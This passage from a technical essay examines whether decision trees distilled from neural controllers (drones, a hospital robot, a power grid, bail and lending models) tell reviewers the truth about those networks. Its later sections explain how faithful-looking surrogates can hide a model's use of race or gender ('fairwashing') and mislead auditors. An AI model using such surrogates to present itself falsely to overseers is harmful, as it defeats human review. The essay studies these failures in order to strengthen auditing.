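The bound is this loose because it treats every disagreement as a failure. Sometimes that is nearly true. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026), a network replaced one component of a physics simulation. Its outputs had an R² of 0.98 on single calls, where 1 is a perfect fit, but it made the simulation fail within two steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree with a few fixed force levels that imitates a network with a continuous range of forces. The two must rarely have chosen exactly the same force, yet the tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps. The tree switched the force back and forth rapidly, whereas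 the network's control was smooth. A reviewer could therefore have learned something true about the network's success from the tree, but not about how much the network would wear the motor.

### Five drones and eighteen properties

The drone study by Farooq and Iqbal is the clearest recent attempt to transfer safety results from trees to networks. In the main experiment, five simulated drones try to capture three stationary targets on a 20 × 20 grid within 200 time steps. At each step a drone stays put or moves one cell, and can exchange messages with drones up to 8 cells away. Two drones in the same cell count as a collision.

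Farooq and Iqbal fitted a separate tree for each drone to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. Trees that tested the raw sensor readings reached a fidelity of 78.2%. Hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, raised this to 97.9% on 20,000 held-out pairs. Letting each tree grow from about 1,800 internal nodes to about 4,200 raised it to 98.3%.

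The researchers next turned the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a random process is to reach a given kind of state. A full model of five drones would have been too large, so for collisions they modelled the drones two at a time, calculated a collision probability for each of the ten pairs, and added these up. If the ten probabilities are correct, their sum is at least as large as the probability of at least one collision. But each drone also reacts to neighbours outside the pair, and the model represents those neighbours by statistics from 1,000 further runs.

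They checked 18 properties: five about safety, six about making progress and seven about cooperation. Sixteen met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. The two that failed were capturing every target in time (43.8%, with 50% required) and dividing up roles (68.8%, with 75% required).

Farooq and Iqbal state the H × ε bound and apply it to their own numbers. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the network's collision probability is at most 0.3% plus 420%. They call this bound vacuous and instead simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes. They report the comparison for six of the 18 properties.

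| Property of a run | Model built from the trees | Networks, simulated | Difference (points) | 95% interval (±) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Any boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | 0.98 |
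| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | 0.68 |

According to the paper's text, the safety differences all lie within their 95% intervals, but in the table every difference is larger than the interval beside it. The intervals are the size expected from sampling error in 10,000 runs, so they show how far the networks' true rates could plausibly be from the simulated ones. The model's figure falls outside that range in all six rows. The collision and boundary rows are close enough for rounding to matter, but the other rows show that the model and the networks behave differently.

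Part of the difference comes from noise that Farooq and Iqbal added to the model to allow for the tree's errors. At each leaf, the model sometimes takes a random action instead of the tree's. Without this noise, the model's figures are 0.25% for collisions, 1.9% for boundary violations and 97.6% for separation. All three are closer to the networks' figures, and the differences now fall within the intervals.

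The networks also did better than the model in all six rows, so relying on the model would have erred on the side of safety. That is reassuring about these drones, but the method doesn't guarantee it, and Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim their estimates are conservative. They also leave two of the five safety properties, deadlock and staying connected, out of the comparison.

To explain why safety carried over better than target capture, they looked at where the trees and networks disagreed. Of the disagreements, 68% came when a drone had at least three neighbours in communication range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. The 7% means little unless we know how often drones are that close. If they are within two cells in 20% of states, the disagreement rate there is 0.7%, a third of the average. If they are that close in 2% of states, the rate there is over 7%, and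 the trees match the networks much less well than average when a collision is possible.

The bound would still be too loose if only disagreements near another drone could cause a collision. Each drone would have about 0.29 of these per run (7% of 4.2), which would add 29 percentage points to the bound on a collision rate that must stay below 1%. That assumption is also too generous, because a drone that turns left where the tree would turn right may meet another drone ten steps later.

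### One fidelity score, five drones

The figure of 4.2 also understates the problem, because 97.9% is the fidelity of one drone's tree, and the coupled runs separate as soon as any of the five drones departs from its tree. If no two drones ever depart in the same time step, at least one departs in 5 × 2.1% = 10.5% of time steps, and H × ε is 21. If all five always depart together, the rate stays at 2.1%. The true rate is probably between these, since departures are concentrated in crowded areas, where several drones may be hard to imitate at once. The study does not report the team's rate, which the proof requires.

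Some evidence suggests that scoring trees separately can hide problems with teamwork. *MAVIPER* compares trees grown jointly for a whole team with trees grown separately for each agent. It tests each kind one tree at a time, with networks controlling the other agents, and also all together. In a game where two defenders must cover two targets, the separately grown trees both tended to attend to the same target. The jointly grown defenders' success rate against a range of opponents was 0.44 higher. *MAVIPER*'s trees are meant for deployment, so the result shows a failure of the trees themselves, not a mistaken inference about a network. But the result also means that five trees, each a good match for its own network, could make a poor model of the five networks together.

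### What the simulation shows without the tree

The 10,000 simulated runs give an estimated collision rate of 0.2% ± 0.09 percentage points for the networks, which is below the 1% limit. This conclusion does not depend on the trees. Farooq and Iqbal present the simulation as confirming that the verified properties transfer, but for these properties the simulation makes the transfer unnecessary.

One possible benefit of the trees is coverage of rare events. A model checker can calculate the probability of a rare failure directly, while simulation needs about three million runs without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in a million runs. But the comparison found that the model and the networks differed by about 0.1 percentage points on collisions, which is a thousand times one in a million, so a very small probability in the model is not evidence of a very small probability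 in the network.

Another answer is that the model can be rechecked under new conditions, such as different starting positions, without refitting the trees. This saves work, but the trees' fidelity was measured under the old conditions, and someone would have to measure it again under the new ones. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) cautions that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are. A tree fitted to simulated runs has the same weakness.

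The trees are probably most useful as a source of tests. If a reader or a model checker finds a situation in which the tree collides, the developers can put the network in that situation and see what it does. The result is true of the network even if the tree imitates it poorly. However, the network may still have faults even if a search of the tree finds none.

A developer can also skip the tree and check the network itself. Once a policy is fixed, the system it controls is a random process with known probabilities, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes applying a model checker to that process. The software can build the process by running the network on each reachable state to get its action, so the result does not depend on ε. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this advantage and say they used trees because the existing tools cannot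 handle several communicating agents. That reason does not apply to a developer with a single controller and a manageable number of states.

### From an auditor's subtree to the network

A human auditor who reads only a subtree of 8 to 15 nodes is even further from the deployed network than the model checker is, because several substitutions separate that subtree from the network.

| Step | What changes | Evidence in the study |
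|---|---|---|
| Subtree to full tree | Over 99% of the nodes are missing from the subtree | No measurement |
| Full tree to checked model | Random errors at the leaves, statistics in place of some neighbours, drones taken in pairs | For three drones, 0.12% collisions by pairs and 0.10% in a joint model |
| Checked model to networks | The model follows the trees, which differ from the networks in 2.1% of decisions per drone | The six simulated properties |

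The simulation compares the two ends of the last row, so errors in the model could partly cancel errors in the trees without anyone noticing. It provides no evidence about the top row. An auditor could approve a sensible 15-node subtree while the drones collide because of a leaf on another path.

The researchers' estimate of the model's error isn't reassuring either. They allow up to 0.08 points of error for each pair, multiply by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, and get 1.68 points, which they describe as leaving the total "well below the 1% safety threshold". But 1.68 points alone is over that threshold. For five drones, the same calculation adds 0.8 points to 0.3%, and the resulting 1.1% is also over. The 0.08 seems to be the change in the total for all pairs when they halved the calibration data. If so, multiplying it by the number of pairs is too pessimistic, but the worst case as stated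 still doesn't support their conclusion.

### How much agreement would be enough

The bound p_N ≤ p_T + ρ is much more useful than H × ε, because developers can measure ρ directly. They run the networks, compute the action each tree would have taken at every step, and record whether the run contained any disagreement. If the collision limit is 1% and the trees' collision rate is 0.3%, then ρ has to be below 0.7%.

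If ρ were 0.7% or more, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent runs would be at most 0.993ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 427. About 430 runs without a disagreement would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that ρ is below 0.7%. If one run contains a disagreement, about 680 runs are needed. The calculation takes the 0.3% as exact, so any error in the checked model reduces the 0.7% allowed for disagreement. The starting positions also have to be right. If five drones were placed independently at random on 400 cells, at least two would start in the same cell in about 2.5% of runs, so the 0.3% figure must assume some rule for keeping them apart.

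Testing the networks directly takes fewer runs. By the same arithmetic, 299 runs without a collision are enough to show that the collision rate is below 1%, however often the networks disagree with the trees. But the 430 runs support a broader conclusion. If the networks almost never depart from the trees in a whole run, every property of a run carries over to within 0.7 points, including properties that nobody had thought of at the time of the tests. The other four safety properties all have margins wider than 0.7 points, so the same 430 runs would cover all five. This breadth is the strongest reason to want a surrogate this close to its network.

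The drone trees fall far short of this requirement. In 430 full-length runs, five drones make 430,000 decisions, and at the measured fidelity about 9,000 of them would be disagreements. The required rate of 0.7% per run allows one disagreement in roughly 143,000 decisions, or a fidelity of 99.9993% per drone. More than doubling the size of the trees only reduced the disagreement rate from 2.1% to 1.7%, so larger trees seem unlikely to meet the requirement. Short runs require a lower fidelity. A single policy that makes five decisions per run, such as a treatment plan with five visits, meets the same 0.7% target with a fidelity of 99.86%.

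For long runs, it would make more sense to weigh disagreements by how much they raise the chance of failure than to count them. A bound proved by Ross and colleagues implies that if a single action by the network, followed by a return to the tree, never raises the chance of failure by more than u, then the network's chance of failure exceeds the tree's by at most u × H × ε, with ε measured on the network's runs. A single u for all states is not much use for drones, because one wrong move next to another drone causes a collision, which puts u close to 1. But a model checker could calculate the increase separately for each disagreement that the developers record. Most increases would probably be close to zero, and the reviewers could concentrate on the rest.

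## Where tree and network diverge in unfamiliar states

A fidelity score and a count of runs without a disagreement both describe only the sampled states. A deployed controller eventually encounters others. A hospital may buy new furniture, or a team of drones may take off from one corner instead of the random positions used in training, a change that Farooq and Iqbal warn could alter their results. The tree and the network can disagree in such conditions even if they agreed on every sampled state, and the fidelity score usually doesn't show where.

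### Beyond the last threshold

A decision tree has a finite number of thresholds, so its outermost leaves cover an unlimited range of inputs. Suppose the hospital robot's tree has a leaf that outputs "stop" for obstacles nearer than 2 metres. If no test on the path to that leaf involves speed, the tree outputs "stop" at both 1 and 10 metres per second.

A network calculates a score for each action and picks the highest, and the scores usually keep changing as the measurements move away from the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line in any direction outward from the origin, once it is past the training range. So suppose that when an obstacle is near, the robot's network computes these scores, where v is the speed in metres per second:

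- stop: 3 + 0.5v
- drive on: 1 + 1.5v

In the reviewed runs, the robot never exceeded 1 metre per second, and the network scored stopping at least one point higher than driving on. The two scores are equal at 2 metres per second. If the robot rolls down a ramp at 2.5 metres per second, stopping scores 4.25 and driving on scores 4.75, so the network drives on. The tree matched the network in every reviewed state, but it incorrectly predicts that the network will stop on the ramp.

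The type of network affects how it behaves outside its training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Past x = 3, a ReLU network continues along roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A tree fitted to either network on the same examples would stay just below 9 after its last threshold.

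Rocha and colleagues discuss evidence that networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often drift towards a constant prediction on data far from their training set. This constant is the single prediction that minimises average training loss, and it may differ from the tree's. If the robot's network learned by imitating human drivers who drove on in 99% of frames, it would probably default to "drive on" for a very strange image, even where the tree's leaf holds "stop".

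### Gaps between the samples

A tree-learning program scores candidate trees only on the samples, so it gives the same score to two trees that differ only on other inputs. Suppose that, in the samples, the robot's network stopped for every obstacle at 1.6 metres or less and drove on for every obstacle at 2.4 metres or more, with no obstacles in between. Any threshold between 1.6 and 2.4 metres fits the samples perfectly, and tree programs commonly choose the midpoint, 2.0 metres.

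The reviewers in the hospital example approved the rule "stop if the obstacle is nearer than 2 metres", but the 2-metre threshold comes from a convention in the tree program. The network might stop only for obstacles nearer than 1.7 metres. It would then drive on towards an obstacle at 1.9 metres, breaking the rule.

Developers who notice the gap can close it easily, because they can run the network on any state. Ten runs, each halving the remaining interval, locate the switch to within a millimetre, but only for one speed, one floor and one kind of obstacle. The distance may differ for other combinations, and with twenty measurements there are far too many combinations to search this way.

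### The same actions from different inputs

A tree can also match a network on every state in the record while using different measurements. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that this can happen even with perfect fidelity.

They sort a model's inputs into desired ones, which users expect a model to use, prohibited ones, which users expect it to leave out, and others that users don't mind either way. A model or an explanation is "acceptable" if it includes the desired inputs and omits the prohibited ones. An explanation is "potentially misleading" if this criterion, together with a minimum fidelity, would lead users to trust the model from its explanation when they would reject the model itself, or the reverse. Theorem 3.1 states that there is a model B and an explanation E of it such that E has perfect fidelity and is potentially misleading. The proof constructs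 one:

1. Let there be two inputs, x₁ (desired) and x₂ (prohibited). Draw x₁ from a standard normal distribution and set x₂ equal to x₁.
2. Let B output 1 if x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. B uses the prohibited input, so it is not acceptable.
3. Let E output 1 if x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. E uses only the desired input, so it is acceptable.
4. Because x₁ = x₂ in every state that occurs, the two tests always give the same result. E therefore has perfect fidelity to B, although the models have no input in common.

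A second theorem shows that this can also happen when the other inputs are enough to reconstruct the prohibited ones approximately. In the paper's user study, such explanations won people's trust.

In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) take the same two models and change only the inputs, making x₁ and x₂ independent. If each input is still positive half the time, the models now agree in only 50% of states. For normally distributed inputs with correlation r, a standard formula gives the agreement as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 95.5% when r is 0.99 and 85.6% when r is 0.9.

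The same thing can happen in the hospital corridor. Suppose the tree tests the distance to an obstacle, while the network responds to the obstacle's width in the camera image. That width is roughly the obstacle's real width divided by its distance. Every obstacle in the reviewed runs was a standard crate 60 centimetres wide. At 2 metres, a crate has an image width of 0.6/2 = 0.3, and the network stops for anything wider than that. For these crates, "wider than 0.3" and "nearer than 2 metres" are the same condition, so the tree's fidelity on the reviewed runs is 100%.

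Then someone leaves a drip stand in the corridor. Its pole is 3 centimetres wide and reaches an image width of 0.3 only when it is 10 centimetres away. The tree's rule would stop the robot at 2 metres, but the network keeps the robot moving until it has almost certainly hit the pole. Recording a million more crates would not have revealed this, because the extra data would have tightened the statistical bounds on disagreement only for corridors that contain nothing but crates.

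Real controllers show similar patterns. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each group of measurements in turn to see how much each model depended on it. Their power-grid network depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mostly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. They warn that the tree's rules may work poorly if the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. They propose the tree as the controller, so their concern is its performance. If the network ran the grid instead, engineers approving the tree would be approving rules about busbars for a controller that depends mostly on line loading. The shuffling test is less reliable when measurements are correlated, but it takes little effort, and a mismatch like this one should prompt more tests.

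In the video game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's. These agents score well in the normal game, but with the opponent hidden, a neural-network agent failed even to catch the ball. A tree that tested only the ball's position might have matched such an agent closely in the normal game.

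In this case, trees helped expose the problem. Delfosse and colleagues found it with agents whose last step is a decision tree distilled from a small network, with inputs such as the distance between two named objects. They could then remove the opponent's position from the inputs. A tree is more likely to reveal such a shortcut if the record contains exceptions to the correlation, because the input the network actually uses then predicts its actions slightly better than the alternative. If the paddle and the ball always lined up exactly, the program that builds the tree would have no basis for choosing between them. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that describing the game in terms of objects does not break the correlation between them.

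### Fitting the tree to altered states

If a record never separates two correlated measurements, developers can separate them artificially. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, called ROPE, alters the recorded inputs and chooses the surrogate E that minimises

average over x of max over δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)).

Here B is the original model, and δ is a limited change to a few measurements. The surrogate must imitate the model both on each input and under the worst permitted change to that input. If its average worst-case error is at most ε, then changing any one measurement by a permitted amount changes the outputs of the surrogate and the model by the same amount, to within 2ε on average. The surrogate E in the two-input proof fails this test because changing x₂ alone can change B's output but never E's.

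ROPE was tested by fitting surrogates to a five-layer network using records from one place, then measuring their fidelity to the network on records from another. The records covered bail decisions in two US states, school results in two districts and diagnoses in two Californian counties. ROPE was compared with MUSE, which fits rule sets to unaltered data.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
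| MUSE rule set | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| One ROPE rule set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| Several ROPE rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

Each cell gives fidelity at the first location, then at the second. A single ROPE rule set loses little fidelity when the data change, partly because its fidelity is lower to begin with. In the bail data, it starts 11 points below MUSE and finishes only 2 points above. Several rule sets, each for a different group of cases, give the best figures throughout, but reviewers have to read all of them and know which one applies.

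ROPE could have caught the drip stand only if the tree had image width as an available input and the permitted alterations were large enough to shrink a 60-centimetre crate to a 3-centimetre pole. Small changes to individual pixels would not do this. Somebody would also have to think of varying the width of obstacles, and a developer who thought of that could simply run a test with a pole in the corridor.

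A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes a simpler check based on the same work. It measures the agreement between surrogate and model before and after the inputs are altered, and counts the surrogate as robust if the difference is small. Reviewers should also ask for both agreement figures, because a surrogate that matches the model equally poorly before and after would get a perfect result.

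### Emergency branches

The branches that safety reviewers care about most often have the least data. Suppose developers fit a tree to 100,000 samples, and only 50 of them reach the branch for a certain emergency. If the tree chooses a different action from the network in all 50 but matches it on every other sample, its fidelity is still 99.95%.

Tree-growing programs give low priority to repairing a branch that very few inputs reach. TREPAN, for example, would first expand a node that 20% of inputs reach, even if the tree were wrong there only 1% of the time.

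Testing on held-out data doesn't help much either. A held-out set of 20,000 states would contain about 10 from this branch. Even if the tree and the network agreed on all 10, the true disagreement rate there could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is probably even greater because consecutive states are so similar. If an emergency lasts 25 decisions, the 50 samples used to fit the branch come from just two incidents.

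The published trees have many leaves fitted to few samples. Farooq and Iqbal fitted about 1,801 leaves per drone to 100,000 samples, an average of 55 per leaf. Those samples came from 1,000 episodes, and the networks collide in about 0.2% of episodes, so the fitting data probably included only about two episodes with a collision. Farooq and Iqbal propose showing auditors the subtrees formed by the paths to collision-prone leaves.

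Dmitruka and Freivalds report that one leaf of the power-grid tree covers 89.6% of the samples. The other 99 leaves share the remaining 10.4%, or about 0.1% each on average. If the test states are spread over the leaves in the same way, a tree that always output the big leaf's action would match the network in at least 68% of states, and the other branches would add at most about 10 of the 78.3 points of fidelity. Dmitruka and Freivalds caution that a surrogate may agree with its network in aggregate and still fail in rare safety-critical cases. They recorded only states with a heavily loaded line, which should help with overloads in general but not with an unusual kind of overload.

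The best remedy is for developers to start a simulator in many different emergencies, let the network respond, and report fidelity for that branch separately. If they test one state from each of 299 independently generated emergencies and the tree and network agree on all of them, the disagreement rate for emergencies generated this way is below 1% with 95% confidence. The emergencies have to be realistic. A program that fills in the other measurements at random may produce a fire alarm during which the robot is both parked and moving at full speed, and agreement on impossible states is not evidence that the tree matches the network in real emergencies.

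### A controlled experiment with simplified transformers

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar data also matches it on unfamiliar data. The original models were small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers made each simplified model by replacing one part of the original transformer's calculation with something simpler, so they did not test decision trees.

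In the first task, the transformer reads a sequence of brackets and predicts the next one. Brackets must close in the right order, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. Friedman and colleagues trained the model on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. They used several test sets of 20,000 sequences to score its predictions of closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. One set used patterns of opening and closing that occurred in training, but with different bracket types. Others had new patterns or deeper nesting. The original model was perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

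To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It does this mainly in its second attention layer, which compares a list of 32 numbers for the current position (the query) with a similar list for each earlier position (the key), and draws most of its information from the best matches. The researchers simplified this layer in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps only the few directions in which the lists vary most across 1,000 training sequences.
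- Clustering replaces each list with the nearest of a small set of typical lists.
- One-hot attention draws only on the single best match instead of a weighted mixture.

A simplified model that used SVD to keep only four of 32 dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures the agreement fell considerably, even though the original still answered almost perfectly. Simplifying by clustering produced the same kind of gap. Anyone who studied these simplified models would have expected the original to fail on inputs it handled correctly.

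One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on familiar and new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. This error is more dangerous for an approval process because reviewers would expect the deployed model to succeed in cases where it fails. The result also shows that a surrogate can pass one test on unfamiliar data and fail another.

Friedman and colleagues traced part of the problem to information the simplified models discarded. In a valid sequence, a bracket and its partner are always separated by an even number of positions, and the simplified models kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some information about exact depth. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. A size-limited decision tree may similarly leave out distinctions that rarely affect the action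 in the review data.

The second task was predicting the next character of code. The researchers trained larger transformers, with four layers, on about 200,000 Java functions and simplified one attention component at a time. Agreement with the original model was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in other languages.

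Some changes in the data produced no gap. Agreement was no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next. In another task, translating short instructions into commands, there was no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations and a small gap when the outputs were longer than any in training.

The models were small, and each simplification changed only one component, leaving the rest of the original network intact. A decision tree keeps none of the network's internal calculation, so it may well diverge more, but the experiment did not measure that.

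Recent studies of control policies come close to an equivalent test but don't run one. The grid study measured agreement on states from the same simulated grid, and the drone study on states from the same kind of random start. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* compares its tree and network on identical recorded states. Delfosse and colleagues changed the game, but they measured how well the agents played, not whether a surrogate still matched its network. Testing this in Pong would take little effort. Researchers could fit a tree to a network's ordinary games, hide the opponent, and count how often the tree and network disagree.

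### Shifted data in a regression study

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured a surrogate's fidelity to a network outside the range of the network's training data. The network predicted California house prices, and the surrogate was a linear formula fitted to those predictions. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income range and tested on the lowest and highest 10%. For numerical predictions, fidelity is an R² score, where 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the network exactly.

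| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity fell sharply in the low-income group but held steady in the high-income group, and the middle group's score did not indicate which of the two would be the problem. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's strongly nonlinear behaviour at low incomes. The use of R² may also have contributed, because it measures the surrogate's errors relative to how much the network's predictions vary. The same errors therefore give a lower score in a group where the predictions are all similar.

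Even if fidelity stays high after a shift, relying on it is risky, because it shows only that the surrogate still resembles the network. In the high-income group, the surrogate described the network as well as before, but the network's error had risen by almost 80%, and the surrogate now predicted prices better than the network did.

The study used a crude surrogate, a linear formula with a fidelity of 0.65, and it tested price prediction rather than control. It still shows that fidelity can hold up under one shift in the data and drop sharply under another.

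### How far an explanation holds

Instead of guessing which shifts will matter, developers can measure how far from a given state the surrogate continues to match the network. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, propose a method called Ecertify, which looks for the largest box around an example in which an explanation keeps a chosen level of fidelity. It works like this:

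1. Choose a small box centred on the example, and query the model at up to Q points inside it.
2. If fidelity is high enough at every point, accept the box and try a larger one, up to twice as wide. Query only the part outside the accepted box.
3. If fidelity is too low at some point, record that point and try a size between the last accepted box and the failure.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and return the largest accepted box.

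The method would suit the corridor robot. The tree and the network both stop for a crate 1.5 metres away, which has an image width of 0.4. As the box of states around this one grows to include image widths below 0.3, the search finds states where the tree stops and the network drives on. The first counterexample would be a slightly narrower crate, such as one about 44 centimetres wide, which has an image width of 0.29 at the same distance. The developers would learn that the network depends on width even if nobody had thought of drip stands.

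The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the share of the box where the models disagree. Ten thousand random queries will almost certainly find a disagreement that covers 0.1% of the box, but about 90% of the time they will miss one that covers 0.001%. Dhurandhar and colleagues also offer search strategies that concentrate on areas where fidelity already looks low, which helps when there are many measurements.

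The accepted boxes can be too small to be useful. For ImageNet photographs, with a required fidelity of 0.75, they extended only about 0.00001 in each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is hundreds of times smaller than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Those tests used simple linear explanations rather than trees, but the same problem arises for a robot with a camera. The corridor search worked because it varied distance and width, two quantities with an obvious meaning. To run it on a network that takes in raw images, the developers would need a simulator that can draw obstacles of any width at any distance, and the search would still cover only the quantities they chose to vary.

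## How a faithful-looking tree can mislead reviewers

Many trees can match the same network equally well, and reviewers usually see only one. Whoever picks that tree has some influence over the verdict, even if every reported figure is accurate. In the hospital corridor, a tree that tests an obstacle's distance and a tree that tests its width in the image would both match the network for every recorded crate, but reviewers would probably prefer the distance rule.

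### Many trees for one network

Two trees that each have 98% fidelity can disagree with each other in up to 4% of states if they make their mistakes in different states. Reviewers can't tell from the two scores how much the trees disagree.

Chance can decide which tree the developers get. When two tests score almost equally at a node, a slightly different sample can change which one the tree-learning program picks, and a different test near the top changes everything below it. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) measured this effect by distilling the same model 100 times, using a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, rather than a neural network. The distilled trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and drawing more samples hardly changed that figure. But all 100 trees had the same structure only when the program could draw up to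 a million inputs for each test.

The number of inputs needed to tell the two best tests apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the number of inputs. For a depression questionnaire with 88 questions to choose from, 86 of 100 attempts produced the same tree when the limit was half a million inputs per test.

Zhou and colleagues point out that this instability matters less if the tree itself makes the decisions. The tree then accurately describes how the decisions are made, even if its structure is partly accidental. But an accidental structure is a problem for reviewers who are using the tree to learn about the network.

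A reproducible tree isn't necessarily the only faithful one. With a million samples, the program can reliably pick a test that is barely better than the runner-up, even though the runner-up would have led to a tree with almost the same fidelity.

### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani, who proved that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can use entirely different inputs from its model, also tested how such surrogates affect people's decisions. They recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail, the process in which US judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a risk classifier should use. The students most clearly favored leaving out race and gender and including previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

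The researchers then built a classifier that went against both preferences by using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students most wanted. In 83% of test cases, it correctly predicted whether a released defendant would flee or commit another crime. Because the classifier was a set of readable rules, the researchers could show it directly to some of the 41 students in this stage and learn what people thought of it when they knew how it worked. The other students each saw one of three rule sets that imitated it. All the students said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

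| What participants saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation without any of the four facts | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with all four | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with only the favoured facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

In their written reasons, the participants mostly cited whether they saw race and gender in the rules. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning doesn't seem to have helped much.

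Participants who saw the surrogate with all four facts reached almost the same verdict as those who saw the classifier, so a surrogate can inform reviewers correctly. But fidelity scores are little help in identifying which surrogates do this. Two rule sets scored 98.9% and 98.2%, a difference of about 56 defendants in a test set of about 8,000, yet willingness to deploy the classifier was 10% with one and 88% with the other.

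The groups were small: Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give their sizes, but the percentages fit groups of 11, 10, 10 and 8, which is two people short of 41. On those numbers, one person in 11 trusted the classifier after seeing it, compared with seven in eight who saw the most flattering imitation. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.1% of the time. But the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that adding the favoured facts made any difference, and leaving out race and gender may have been enough.

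In the same paper, Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people explore the model as a remedy, instead of giving them one fixed explanation. They gave the remaining six participants a tool that produces further explanations on request, such as how the classifier treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. This is encouraging, but with six people the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. These participants also had an obvious question to ask, and reviewers of a controller may not have one.

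### How much unfairness a faithful surrogate can hide

Some developers may deliberately choose a surrogate that makes their model look better than it is. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a favourable prediction. They looked for rule lists that imitated an unfair random forest but appeared at most half as unfair. The table shows the most faithful ones they found.

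| Prediction task | Forest's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by gender | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

They also ran an auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence on a model's predictions. In the income task, gender was the second most important input to the forest and the least important to the rule list. In the reoffending task, race ranked fifth for the original and thirteenth for the surrogate. An auditor who ran this tool on the surrogate instead of the original would have underestimated how much the original relied on gender and race.

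A fidelity of 74.8% might make a reviewer suspicious, but later surrogates matched the original more closely. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues studied four datasets, several kinds of original model (including neural networks) and four measures of unfairness. In every combination, they found a surrogate less than half as unfair as the original, with fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. Those figures are for surrogates that add up weighted inputs, although the study also covered rule lists and decision trees. The fairer surrogates were only slightly less faithful than surrogates fitted for fidelity alone.

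A surrogate can hide a gap in approval rates with little loss of fidelity, as a hypothetical lender shows. The lender's network approves 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants, who make up a tenth of the total. The surrogate makes the same decisions except that it also approves some minority applicants the network refused, which raises the minority's approval rate to 60%. It differs from the network on 20% of minority applicants, or 2% of all applicants, so its fidelity is 98% even though it doesn't show the network's 20-point gap.

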